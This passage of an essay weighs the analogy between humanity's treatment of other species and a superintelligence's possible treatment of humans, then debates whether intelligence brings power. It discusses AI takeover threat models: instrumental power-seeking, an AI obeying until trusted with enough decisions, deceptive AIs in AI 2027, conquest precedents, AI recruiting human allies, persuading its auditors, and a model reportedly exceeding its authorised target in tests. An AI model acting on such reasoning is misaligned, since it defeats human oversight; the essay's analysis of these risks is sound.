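People harmed gorillas mostly by taking over their land, but they hunted rhinos for their horns. Rhino horn is mostly keratin, the material in fingernails. Buyers, mostly in Asia, have used it in traditional medicine, in carvings and as a sign of wealth. About half a million rhinos lived in Africa and Asia a century ago, and about 27,000 remain, according to Down To Earth's *The near-extinction of rhinos is at risk of being normalised*.

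Vets can remove most of a rhino's horn without killing the animal by sedating it and sawing the horn off, and the horn grows back. Poachers usually kill the rhino because that is quicker and safer for them. Conservationists now remove rhinos' horns the way vets do, to make the animals less attractive to poachers. The International Rhino Foundation's *Global Rhino Count Shows Javan Rhinos Dwindling in Southeast Asia* supports the practice.

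South Africa had at least 15,096 rhinos at the end of 2025, nearly 5 percent more than a year earlier, according to Mail & Guardian's *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025* (2026). Poachers killed 2.2 percent of the country's rhinos that year. The government estimates that the population could sustain losses of about 3.5 percent, which is only about 200 more animals a year. The International Rhino Foundation's *2025 State of the Rhino* (2025) reports that Africa's black rhinos had increased to 6,788, but its white rhinos had fallen from 17,464 in 2023 to 15,752 in 2024.

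Two Asian rhino species are much closer to extinction, and ending poaching would not be enough to save them. The last 50 or so Javan rhinos all live in one coastal park, where a single tsunami could kill them all, according to Hindustan Times' *Africa's rhinos often get spotlight*. Fewer than 50 Sumatran rhinos remain, scattered so widely that some may never meet a mate. Ten of them live in a sanctuary where staff feed and guard them and manage their breeding. Five calves were born there between 2012 and 2023.

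People also have things that a machine might want, such as money, passwords, computers and the legal authority to sign contracts. A machine could take these without killing anyone, but it might kill people anyway if that were easier, just as poachers kill rhinos for horns that could be removed harmlessly. People might survive by giving up whatever made them worth attacking, much as rhinos are dehorned to deter poachers, but they would lose some of their remaining power.

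### Horses

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers who bought tractors stopped breeding replacements and sold many of their old animals for slaughter. They also no longer needed the land, perhaps a quarter of American cropland, that had grown feed for working animals.

In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economist Gregory Clark explains why the number of working horses fell. There was always some wage, he writes, at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before, and their owners could still feed them, but there was now a cheaper way to get the work done.

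In 1983, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted that the role of human workers in production would shrink as the role of horses had. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee discussed the comparison in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), but pointed out that people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote. The 2025 essay *Horses*, by Andy Jones of Anthropic, warns that replacement can come suddenly after long, steady progress, as it did when engines replaced horses after about two centuries of improvement. Farm horses took several decades to replace, though, which is sudden only compared with the engine's long history.

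Horses lost control of their lives thousands of years ago, when people began to breed them and decide where they lived. Tractors and other engines later removed the main reason for keeping so many of them. A species can therefore lose its independence while it is useful to people but not suffer the worst consequences until they no longer need it. This comparison doesn't depend on a more intelligent rival, since tractors have no intelligence.

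Human numbers would not have to fall as horse numbers did, because employers do not breed their workers. Even horses did not disappear, and the United States still has several million, mostly because people enjoy riding, racing and keeping them. But people could lose their income and the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Whether wages would collapse is a separate economic question.

Przewalski's horse, a wild relative of the domestic horse, survives because people bred it in captivity. It died out in the wild in the 1960s, but zoos had kept a small population bred from about a dozen animals. Conservationists began returning descendants of that population to Mongolia in the 1990s.

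### Livestock, dogs and cats

If a species' success were simply a matter of numbers or weight, cattle and pigs would be doing better than people. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated how much carbon the bodies of each group of living things contain:

| Group | Biomass, in billions of tonnes of carbon | Share of all mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock, mostly cattle and pigs | 0.1 | 60% |
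| Humans | 0.06 | 36% |
| Wild mammals, on land and at sea | 0.007 | 4% |

Livestock weigh more in total than humans do, and about fourteen times as much as all wild mammals. But farmers decide when they breed, where they live and when they die. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627, while cattle now number more than a billion. Cattle spread across the world because they were useful to people, but their usefulness gave them no influence over what people did with them.

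Breeding has also changed the animals themselves. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014), in *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, raised three strains of meat chickens on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 2005 strain weighed more than four times as much as the 1957 strain. Fast growth is profitable for farmers, but it often has the unintended side effect of giving the birds leg and heart problems.

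A superintelligence would have no obvious reason to farm humans. They would be a poor source of energy, since a body gives out less than its food contains, and a poor source of labour once machines could work more cheaply. An AI might still keep people for other reasons, such as research or a badly stated goal from its makers to have large numbers of happy humans. In that case, a large human population could be a sign of how completely machines controlled the world.

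Dogs and cats have a much better life than most livestock. Many owners pay for their operations and grieve when they die. The owners still decide what the animals eat, when they go out and whether they have young, and they prevent millions of pets from ever breeding. Affection for pets has not prevented harmful breeding. People have bred bulldogs for large heads and narrow hips, so vets deliver most bulldog puppies by caesarean section.

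In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia that shows how breeding can change what an animal wants. His team bred from the farmed foxes that were friendliest to people. Within a few generations, some pups wagged their tails and whined for human attention, unlike ordinary farmed foxes. The tame foxes seem to enjoy human company, but people selected them for this, so it is poor evidence that depending on people is good for foxes.

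People cared for by machines could live as comfortably as well-kept dogs, as Butler half expected in the nineteenth century. They could also come to like the arrangement, especially if the machines influenced how children grew up or which children were born. Surveys of human satisfaction would then be poor evidence of whether humans had lost anything.

Humans could come to depend on AI without being captured. On one account of how dogs arose, some wolves lived on scraps near human camps, and those least afraid of people got the most food. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a similar series of small steps for humans and AI. A company checks its AI's work carefully at first, then stops after months without a correction. It gives the AI broader tasks, and later access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that refuse to do the same fall behind.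 Each step is profitable for the company that takes it, but the steps become hard to reverse once the AI runs power grids or financial systems.

Hendrycks' account is partly a thought experiment, and he calls it far from certain. Companies can keep people in charge where mistakes are expensive or where the law requires it. The comparison with wolves is also limited, because people can foresee, at least in outline, what will become of their descendants, which wolves could not do.

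### Neanderthals

Domestic animals are far less intelligent than modern humans, but the Neanderthals came much closer. They made tools, controlled fire and hunted large animals, and they lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years before they disappeared.

Researchers disagree about why Neanderthals died out. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, and the genome of one woman from Siberia shows that her parents were as closely related as half-siblings. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Vaesen et al., 2019) simulated such populations without any competition from modern humans. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest populations. When the simulations also included chance events and Allee effects, which are disadvantages of being few, such as difficulty finding a mate, even populations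 of several thousand could die out within 10,000 years.

A different simulation suggests that modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction. Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, found that abrupt climate change and interbreeding had only minor effects. Neanderthals died out at a realistic time in his model only if modern humans were considerably better at obtaining the same food. Both simulations depend on numbers that nobody can measure directly, including the size of the Neanderthal population. The causes may also have worked together, since competition for food would have shrunk groups that were already small.

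Displacement of this kind can be very slow. If a population of 10,000 lost 2 percent of its members in each generation, it would drop below 100 after about 230 generations, or nearly 6,000 years. No one alive at the time would have noticed a defeat. There may have been violence between the two groups, but a decline this slow could happen without it.

Neanderthals did not disappear completely, since most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa inherit around 2 percent of their DNA from them. If something similar happened to humans, AI would gradually take over the resources and roles that people depend on, while some of what people had created would survive in the machines. Some might consider that a kind of inheritance, but by Ord's standard it could still be an existential catastrophe.

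Of all these cases, the Neanderthals provide the best evidence that near-equality is no protection.

### Rats and ants

Brown rats live in most of the world's cities, although hardly anyone wants them there. They depend heavily on food that people throw away, but they do not need people's goodwill. They hide in drains and walls and breed several times a year, so the survivors of a poisoning campaign can soon replace the dead.

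People can get rid of rats if they care enough. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters spread about 300 tonnes of poison bait over South Georgia, a remote island in the South Atlantic whose rats were eating the eggs and chicks of seabirds. Inspectors found no rats there in 2018. Nobody could do the same in London, because the bait would endanger too many people and pets, and rats would return by road and ship. The presence of humans therefore helps protect rats in cities.

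Ants are even harder to remove. Starting in the 1950s, American authorities tried to eradicate imported fire ants from the South by dropping insecticides from aircraft. The chemicals killed much other wildlife, but the fire ants still spread. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) estimates that the planet has about 20 quadrillion ants, which contain more carbon than all wild birds and mammals combined.

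Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position beside a superintelligence to that of an anthill on land that engineers plan to flood for a hydroelectric project. The engineers don't hate ants, but the anthill is in the way. The comparison illustrates well how little individuals might matter, but it is more reassuring about the fate of the whole species than Hawking intended, because building dams has not wiped out ants.

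Like rats, humans live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, but they breed as slowly as gorillas and are much easier to find than ants. Some people might survive on the edges of a machine economy by using what the machines wasted. But they would have no more influence over the machines' plans than a thriving rat population has over whether a city builds a new sewer.

### Which outcomes need hostility

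These cases involve at least six mechanisms, and several often affect the same species. Gorillas, for example, lost land to farmers and then gained protection, partly because tourists would pay to see them.

| Mechanism | Clearest cases | What the stronger side has to want |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for resources | Gorillas, perhaps Neanderthals | The same land or food |
| Demand for something the weaker side has | Rhinos | The horn |
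| Loss of usefulness | Horses | The same work done more cheaply |
| Selective breeding | Livestock, dogs, foxes | A more useful or pleasing animal |
| Protection by goodwill | Mountain gorillas, Przewalski's horse | The survival of the species, for its own sake or for profit |
| Being too small or hardy to control | Rats, ants | Too little to pay the cost of removal |

None of the six requires hostility, in the sense of wanting others to suffer or die for its own sake. Competition and loss of usefulness require only indifference, and selective breeding is compatible with affection. Poachers must be willing to kill, but they want the horn, and many would presumably be happy to get it without killing. Pest control comes closest to hostility because its purpose is to kill the rats, but people want them dead to keep food clean and seabirds healthy.

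Step (4) of the argument, which concerns conflicting goals, can therefore be true of quite ordinary goals. An AI would harm humans, even without hating them, if it had a goal incompatible with their needs, had the power to achieve it, and gave too little weight to human welfare.

Protection by goodwill, by contrast, requires somebody to want the weaker species to survive and to keep paying for that. An absence of hostility would not have been enough to save the mountain gorillas, which needed guards, vets and a continuing income from tourism. Groups that were not habituated to humans slowly declined with only ordinary patrols to protect them, even though these patrols were already unusually intensive.

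### Loss of control is better supported than extinction

Neanderthals and aurochs died out, but most of the species in these cases still exist, including gorillas, rhinos, horses, dogs, rats and ants. Some are far more numerous than they would have been without humans, but none of the survivors has any deliberate influence on human plans. The cases therefore fit a forecast of human extinction less well than a forecast that humans would lose control. Extinction is also the stronger claim, because an extinct species controls nothing, while a species can lose control and survive.

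But the list is biased towards survivors. People making the argument usually choose familiar living animals, and few mention Steller's sea cow, a huge, slow relative of the manatee. Hunters had wiped it out by about 1768, 27 years after European explorers first described it. Such losses are uncommon among mammals as a whole, with fewer than 100 of more than 6,000 species known to have died out since 1500. But humans are large mammals, and the large mammals that Dembitzer and colleagues studied died out at a much higher rate.

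Industrial societies are only about two centuries old, so it is too early to assume that the species that have survived them so far are safe. The Javan rhino still exists, for example, but that is poor evidence that weaker species usually survive.

Even the evidence for loss of control is incomplete. Gorillas lost land, numbers and safety, but they never planned their own future, so humans could not take that ability away from them. Neanderthals may have planned somewhat as humans do, but they left no record of what losing control was like or whether they could have prevented it. These cases show that a species can become dependent on a more powerful one and be unable to change its situation. It is a fairly natural inference that humans would lose an ability gorillas never had, but the cases do not show this directly.

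Humans may come to depend on a superintelligence as other species depend on humans, but the reasons those species survived may not carry over as well. Many lasted because humans needed them for food or transport, liked their company, or lacked the resources to remove them. A superintelligence might have none of those needs and fewer of those limits, though its makers could try to make it care about human welfare.

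## Whether greater intelligence brings power

Step (3) is the claim that if AI is more intelligent than humans, it will control them. Critics often reply that the smartest people don't run the world. They may mean that most clever people don't want to run it, or that clever people who tried would usually fail. The difference matters because an AI that didn't want power could be safe however capable it became, while one that wanted power but lacked the means might acquire them later.

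### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media that humans would still be the "apex species" once AI was more intelligent than they were. The Decoder reported his view that the debate about existential risk wrongly equates intelligence with dominance. LeCun thinks some people want to dominate because humans evolved in hierarchical groups, as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves did. He says orangutans, which are also intelligent but live mostly alone, have no drive to dominate. Political leaders often employ people more intelligent than themselves, most of whom don't want the leader's job. LeCun expects engineers to design AI that, like those employees, doesn't want to take charge.

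He had made a similar case in 2019 with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. According to the summary in Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world*, they argued that intelligence helps an agent achieve a goal but does not supply the goal. In their view, people associate intelligence with ambition because it helped human ancestors survive and dominate, but AI has no such ancestry.

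Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports LeCun here, since it implies that a very intelligent AI need not value dominance. But such an AI might still seek power as a means to another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagines a robot built only to play chess well. Unless its designers were careful, it would have reasons to copy itself onto other machines, acquire more computing power and resist being switched off. Bostrom later listed several instrumental incentives, including survival, better technology, more resources and keeping one's present goals.

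The writer Karl von Wendt applied this reasoning to LeCun's post in *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*. He argues that agents compete for dominance whenever their goals conflict, even if none of them enjoys dominating. A comment on his post adds that even animals often dominate others to get food or mates. Adult male orangutans, for example, fight over females even though they live alone.

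Von Wendt also distrusts the comparison with loyal staff, since dictators often start out working for someone else. Stalin, for example, became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, when the post looked largely administrative. He used it to fill the party with people who owed him their jobs. Von Wendt thinks an AI's easiest route to power might likewise be to do exactly what people expect until they have handed it enough decisions.

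This answer to LeCun requires the AI to have long-term goals. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to get better at chess. The same is true of Omohundro's robot if it cares only about the current game. It has a reason to take over a data centre only if it also cares about games it will play much later.

Power must also help enough to justify the risk of seeking it. Let q be the chance that an agent achieves its goal by simply getting on with the job, and s the chance that an attempt to seize power would succeed. Suppose, to keep things simple, that success would guarantee the goal and failure would get the agent shut down. Seizing power is then the better plan only if:

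s > q

If an AI has a 95 percent chance of arranging a satisfactory holiday without taking over the world, a takeover is worth trying only if it is almost certain to succeed. If people would never let the AI achieve its goal, its chance of achieving it without a takeover, q, is close to zero, and even a plan that will probably fail looks worth trying. Some goals also have no upper limit. An agent that wants as much money as possible, and would make k times as much with power as without it, should try to take power whenever its chance of success, s, is greater than 1/k. If k is 1,000, a chance of one in 500 is good enough.

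Grace makes the same point with her own goals. She would like a good romance, and ruling the universe might help a little, but the effort required makes the idea absurd. She agrees that taking over would probably be easier for an AI than for her. But how much easier is an empirical question, and few people who make the argument try to answer it.

Finally, the calculation assumes an agent that compares every available plan and picks the best. Grace doubts that all useful systems would work like this. She imagines a household robot that tidies reliably using a huge number of fixed responses, without looking for new ways to do it. An AI could also try to make Walmart profitable the way a person would, with forecasts and business plans, and never consider manipulating everybody's brains. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways,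 and they may want the same from AI. But companies would also pay well for a system that could run a project for a year without supervision, which would need something much closer to a long-term goal.

The incentive to seek power is stronger for small amounts than for world domination. Extra computing time or access to one more database takes little effort to seek and often helps. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in nearly half of OpenAI's tests, although nobody had given it a wish to dominate. This is weak evidence about ambition, but better evidence that a system can exceed its authorisation without being ambitious.

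In a 2019 online exchange with Russell, LeCun said people would have to be extremely foolish to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He and his critics therefore disagree more about whether engineers can reliably build those safeguards than about what intelligence is. If engineers can, LeCun is probably right that a very intelligent AI could remain a contented assistant.

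### The cleverest people do not rule

Human societies provide some evidence about how much intelligence would help an AI gain power if it wanted to. Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, where the army tested nearly all young men, usually at 18, and graded their cognitive ability from 1 to 9.

In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched the intelligence test scores of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 with records of who later held political office. The average mayor had scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and the average member of parliament about 0.84. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one man in five scored higher than the average member of parliament. Average scores rose from unsuccessful council candidates to councillors, then mayors, then members of parliament. Politicians also outscored their own brothers, so the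 link between scores and office is not simply due to some families being both clever and well connected.

Intelligence therefore seems to help people gain office, at least in Sweden, but many people who score higher than politicians have much less political power. The table gives average scores from 2011 on the cognitive test and on a separate leadership assessment, in which army psychologists interviewed recruits and judged qualities such as maturity, persistence and emotional stability.

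| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Political scientists scored higher on the cognitive test than politicians, and doctors scored highest. The academics had the lowest leadership scores in the table, as one would expect if leading takes something besides intelligence.

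In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) used the same kind of military records for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of at least 10 billion kronor, about $1.3 billion) was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability. The personality assessment predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive test did. On a measure combining both scores with height, which was also slightly predictive, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5 percent.

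Even so, for every large-company chief executive, more than 100 managers had a better combination of these traits than the median chief executive but never got such a job during those seven years. Most of them had to miss out because there were so few of these jobs. But if companies had chosen purely on these traits, hardly anyone except other chief executives would have outscored the median one. The traits also accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chief executives received.

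The army's scores cover only men in one stable democracy, and neither study fully separates wanting power from being able to get it. Many clever people may never stand for parliament because they prefer other work, such as medicine. The highest grade on the cognitive scale also covers the top 4 percent, so it does not distinguish a bright engineer from the most gifted mathematician in the country.

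If intelligence and power were modestly correlated, and the relationship stayed linear far above the human average, even great intelligence would bring an AI rather little power. Suppose the correlation were 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration. Someone one standard deviation above average in intelligence would then be, on average, 0.2 standard deviations above average in power. An AI ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be only two above average in power. It would have more power than about 98 percent of people, but well over 100 million people would still have more power than it did.

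But there is no good reason to expect power to rise in proportion to intelligence. Nearly all the men in the Swedish data could read a contract, follow an argument and recognise a bribe. Gorillas can do none of these things, and they have much less power than one would predict from the earnings of slightly less intelligent Swedes. The Swedish evidence refutes the claim that the more intelligent party always wins, but it can't show what would happen if one party were as far ahead of the other as humans are ahead of gorillas.

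Grace thinks people probably differ enough for such comparisons to be informative. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. By rough estimates, a player making random moves would be 400 to 2,800 points below an amateur. Machines reached amateur strength in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, so they took decades to cross the human range. Much of that range comes from practice, however, so it shows large differences in chess skill more clearly than large differences in intelligence.

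Chess shows that a difference in ability can be decisive. A player rated 400 points higher than their opponent can expect to score about 91 percent of the available points. But both players start with the same pieces, and neither can draw on outside resources. A grandmaster who starts without a queen will still beat a beginner but will usually lose to a strong club player. Whether an AI's greater intelligence would outweigh the advantages people start with depends on the size of its lead and of those advantages.

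### Money, rights and trust

Grace lists some things besides intelligence that people need for power: money, social standing, allies, a reputation for honesty, and freedom from discrimination. How much people can do with their abilities also depends on their position and legal rights, as it did for Bob in modern America. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also observes that writers and comedians, who display their intelligence to an audience, more often become rich and famous than scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world.

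An AI could start with few of these advantages and gain them over time. This would require the more intelligent party to increase its share of control even when its rival starts with far more, and Grace knows of no reason to expect this in general. If AIs held 1 percent of the world's resources and humans held the rest, the AIs' holdings would need to grow 99-fold relative to humans' holdings to equal them. That would take about 48 years if the AIs' holdings grew 10 percent faster each year than humans' did, or about 11 years if they grew 50 percent faster.

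Those figures are based on the assumption that the AIs keep what they earn. Grace expects the AIs' owners to receive the proceeds, at least at first. An AI that writes advertisements for a company receives no wage, and it gains influence only if it can slip something into the text that serves its own goals. People may also be reluctant to employ AIs whose values they can't check, and where trust matters they may prefer a person using simpler software, even if the AI would do the job better.

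In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives trust an even larger role. He notes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks people draw the wrong lesson from games such as Go and Diplomacy, which reward strategic reasoning and little else. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government's authority and do what it asks. Training an AI to write better software doesn't obviously bring it closer to that kind of authority.

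Patel does not conclude that intelligence is unimportant. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ is only modestly related to income but a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The national figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because test data from many countries are poor and wealth raises scores through schooling and health. Trevithick's example still shows that a society can gain power from intelligence that does little for the people who have it.

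If AI follows this pattern, Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary ways, without any single machine outthinking humanity. One reader replied that an AI could combine social skill and scientific understanding, which people divide among themselves. A physicist may be bad at politics, for example, and a president may not know what physics makes possible. Thousands of copies of a system that understood both might not need the authority that Patel describes, or might be very good at obtaining it. Such a combination is possible in principle, but the reader does not explain how understanding politics would enable the copies to make officials obey them.

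Adam Elkus argues in The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* that clever plans fail at this last step. He calls the many real-world obstacles to a plan "friction", a term from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin relied on his secret services to report how Ukrainians would respond and to recruit collaborators. Informants, spies and senior officers each told their superiors what they wanted to hear, and Putin badly misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight. An AI without a body would depend on people at least as much. Those people might also cheat it, as Uber and Lyft drivers did when they coordinated to make the companies' software raise fares.

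Elkus grants that this doesn't refute the stories of AI takeover, and friction also affects the people who would have to stop a takeover. Governments get false reports too, and a company may not want to hear that its best product is untrustworthy. Putin's failure is good evidence that intelligence and power together don't guarantee success. But he stayed in charge of Russia, so a ruler can make an enormous mistake and still keep control.

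### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that modern humans are already superintelligent compared with their ancestors in terms of power, because most of that power comes from technology. They think AI can continue this trend. It could become far more capable while the people who use it gain the power, as long as those people don't give the AI too much power of its own.

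The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, disagrees. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply that Scott Alexander wrote with the group, argues among other things that AI was already spreading much faster than earlier technologies had. In the darker ending of AI 2027, American leaders give AI systems more and more authority over research, industry and weapons because they fear falling behind China. The AIs are deceptive, but they get much of their power from people who give it willingly. The scenario shows that whether capability leads to power depends on people's decisions, and that competition could push them to make bad ones, though it can't show that such an outcome is likely.

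In February 2026, Noah Smith described AI as smarter than people. He later asked on his blog, Noahpinion, why it had changed so little. An AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, but people still commuted and collected their pay much as before, employment had not changed much, and productivity was growing at a decent but unremarkable rate. Smith quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other obstacles that slow the use of new technology.

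Smith also considers the more radical idea that intelligence has diminishing returns. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, more polishing achieves little. Smith adds that some things may be impossible for any mind to predict, because a tiny error in measuring the present can grow into a huge error in a forecast. He quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections.

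If they are right, a superintelligence would have a much smaller advantage in politics than in mathematics. But winning power doesn't require perfect election forecasts. A slightly better forecaster who can bet many times can still end up with most of the money, provided that other people keep betting against it.

In Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Francis Fukuyama argues that a shortage of intelligence isn't what limits economic growth today, because a machine that designs a better mousetrap still needs someone or something to make it. This is a strong argument against a sudden economic explosion but a weaker one against a loss of control. A military coup can put a country under new rulers in one night without producing anything. AI could also greatly increase output and leave the same people in charge.

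Smith expects AI to matter a great deal, partly because it can absorb knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors for the machines that manufacture computer chips, and he says nobody fully knows how, even at Zeiss, because the knowledge consists of many small techniques spread among its employees. Chinese refiners have spent four decades building up similar knowledge about separating rare-earth metals, which lets China threaten to cut off other countries' supply. Smith thinks AI connected to cameras and sensors could learn such techniques quickly without being cleverer than the workers. If so, AI might soon learn some of the skills that bring power, though a factory's owner would still control what the AI could observe there.

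### Small forces that took empires

In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 Spanish soldiers captured Atahualpa, the ruler of the Inca empire, in the middle of his own territory with his army camped nearby. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, discusses this and two other cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). The conquerors were no more intelligent than the people they defeated, so the cases show what can bring power when intelligence is roughly equal.

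Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. They had steel weapons, horses and guns, but could not have defeated the Aztec empire alone. Most of the army that took its capital in 1521 came from Tlaxcala and other peoples who hated Aztec rule. Smallpox had reached the city the year before and killed a large part of its population, including the emperor. When Pizarro arrived, the Inca empire had just been through a civil war, which may have followed an earlier ruler's death from a European disease.

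Disease explains much less of what Afonso de Albuquerque achieved for Portugal. The people around the Indian Ocean had lived with smallpox for centuries, and many had guns. But his ships and cannon were better, and he used them to capture Goa in 1510 and the rich trading city of Malacca in 1511 with little more than a thousand men. Kokotajlo takes the three cases together as evidence that a fairly small advantage in technology, combined with experience and cunning, can be enough for a tiny group to take control of a large region.

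The cases show that a small force with little local power at the start can take control, which weakens the objection that AIs would begin without money or political office. Cortés recruited most of his army after he arrived, from people who thought they were using him against an old enemy. An AI might find human allies in the same way, because people who dislike one another more than they fear the AI would have reason to accept its help.

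But the cases also show that intelligence did not decide these contests. The Spanish and Portuguese had ships and steel because their societies had developed them over centuries, and the people they attacked could not quickly buy or copy them. By contrast, people would have most of the technology that an AI had, at least at first. The examples also include only successes. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived the journey to Mexico. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. A historical estimate of an AI's chances would have to count such failures, and Kokotajlo's three cases can show only that this kind of takeover is possible.

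### How persuasive AI already is

Persuasion is one way ability can lead to influence, and researchers have measured it directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

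The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings and how much further AI moved them.

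| Persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | Lead of the AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no individual debater or layperson who was clearly more persuasive than the AI, before or after coaching.

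The AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones.

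This result fits both sides of the argument about limits. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The slowed-down AI did no better than good human debaters, as we would expect if people were already close to the limit of how persuasive a short message can be. But nobody has to slow an AI down outside an experiment, and at full speed the AI beat the debaters with arguments of the same quality.

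The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. Participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had an unrelated conversation, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. This is some evidence against the prediction, though giving a few pence to charity is only very mildly against one's interests.

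Most of these effects soon faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the first three experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Repeated conversations might produce more lasting changes, but the experiments did not test this.

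The participants were also paid to talk with a stranger by text for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters or officials would do voluntarily. A friend or a trusted doctor might have been more persuasive than either the debaters or the AI. Moving a stranger's opinion of a policy by a few points is very different from persuading a general to disobey orders or an engineer to leave a system unguarded.

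In all four experiments, people decided what the AI should argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could therefore go to those who can most easily afford such systems, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions they defend. But they find the consequences hard to predict, and think cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. The researchers also warn that a misaligned AI could use the same ability on the people who audit it. If such an AI could persuade the few people who decide what it is allowed to do, it would not need to win over the public.

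## How humans' position differs from that of gorillas

People have several advantages that gorillas lacked. They still decide what AI systems can do, and they choose how to build and train them. They can also use AI themselves, make agreements with it, and own nearly everything it needs to run. Some of these advantages look likely to last, while others would shrink as AI improved.

### Choosing what to build

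The ancestors of gorillas and humans diverged roughly ten million years ago, and gorillas had no influence over how humans evolved after that. If gorillas had been able to choose among many possible humans, they could have picked the ones most devoted to gorillas. People have something like that choice with AI, which is why Carlsmith thinks this difference weakens the species comparison more than his other doubts do. He adds in a footnote that having some control over how AI develops doesn't mean having enough.

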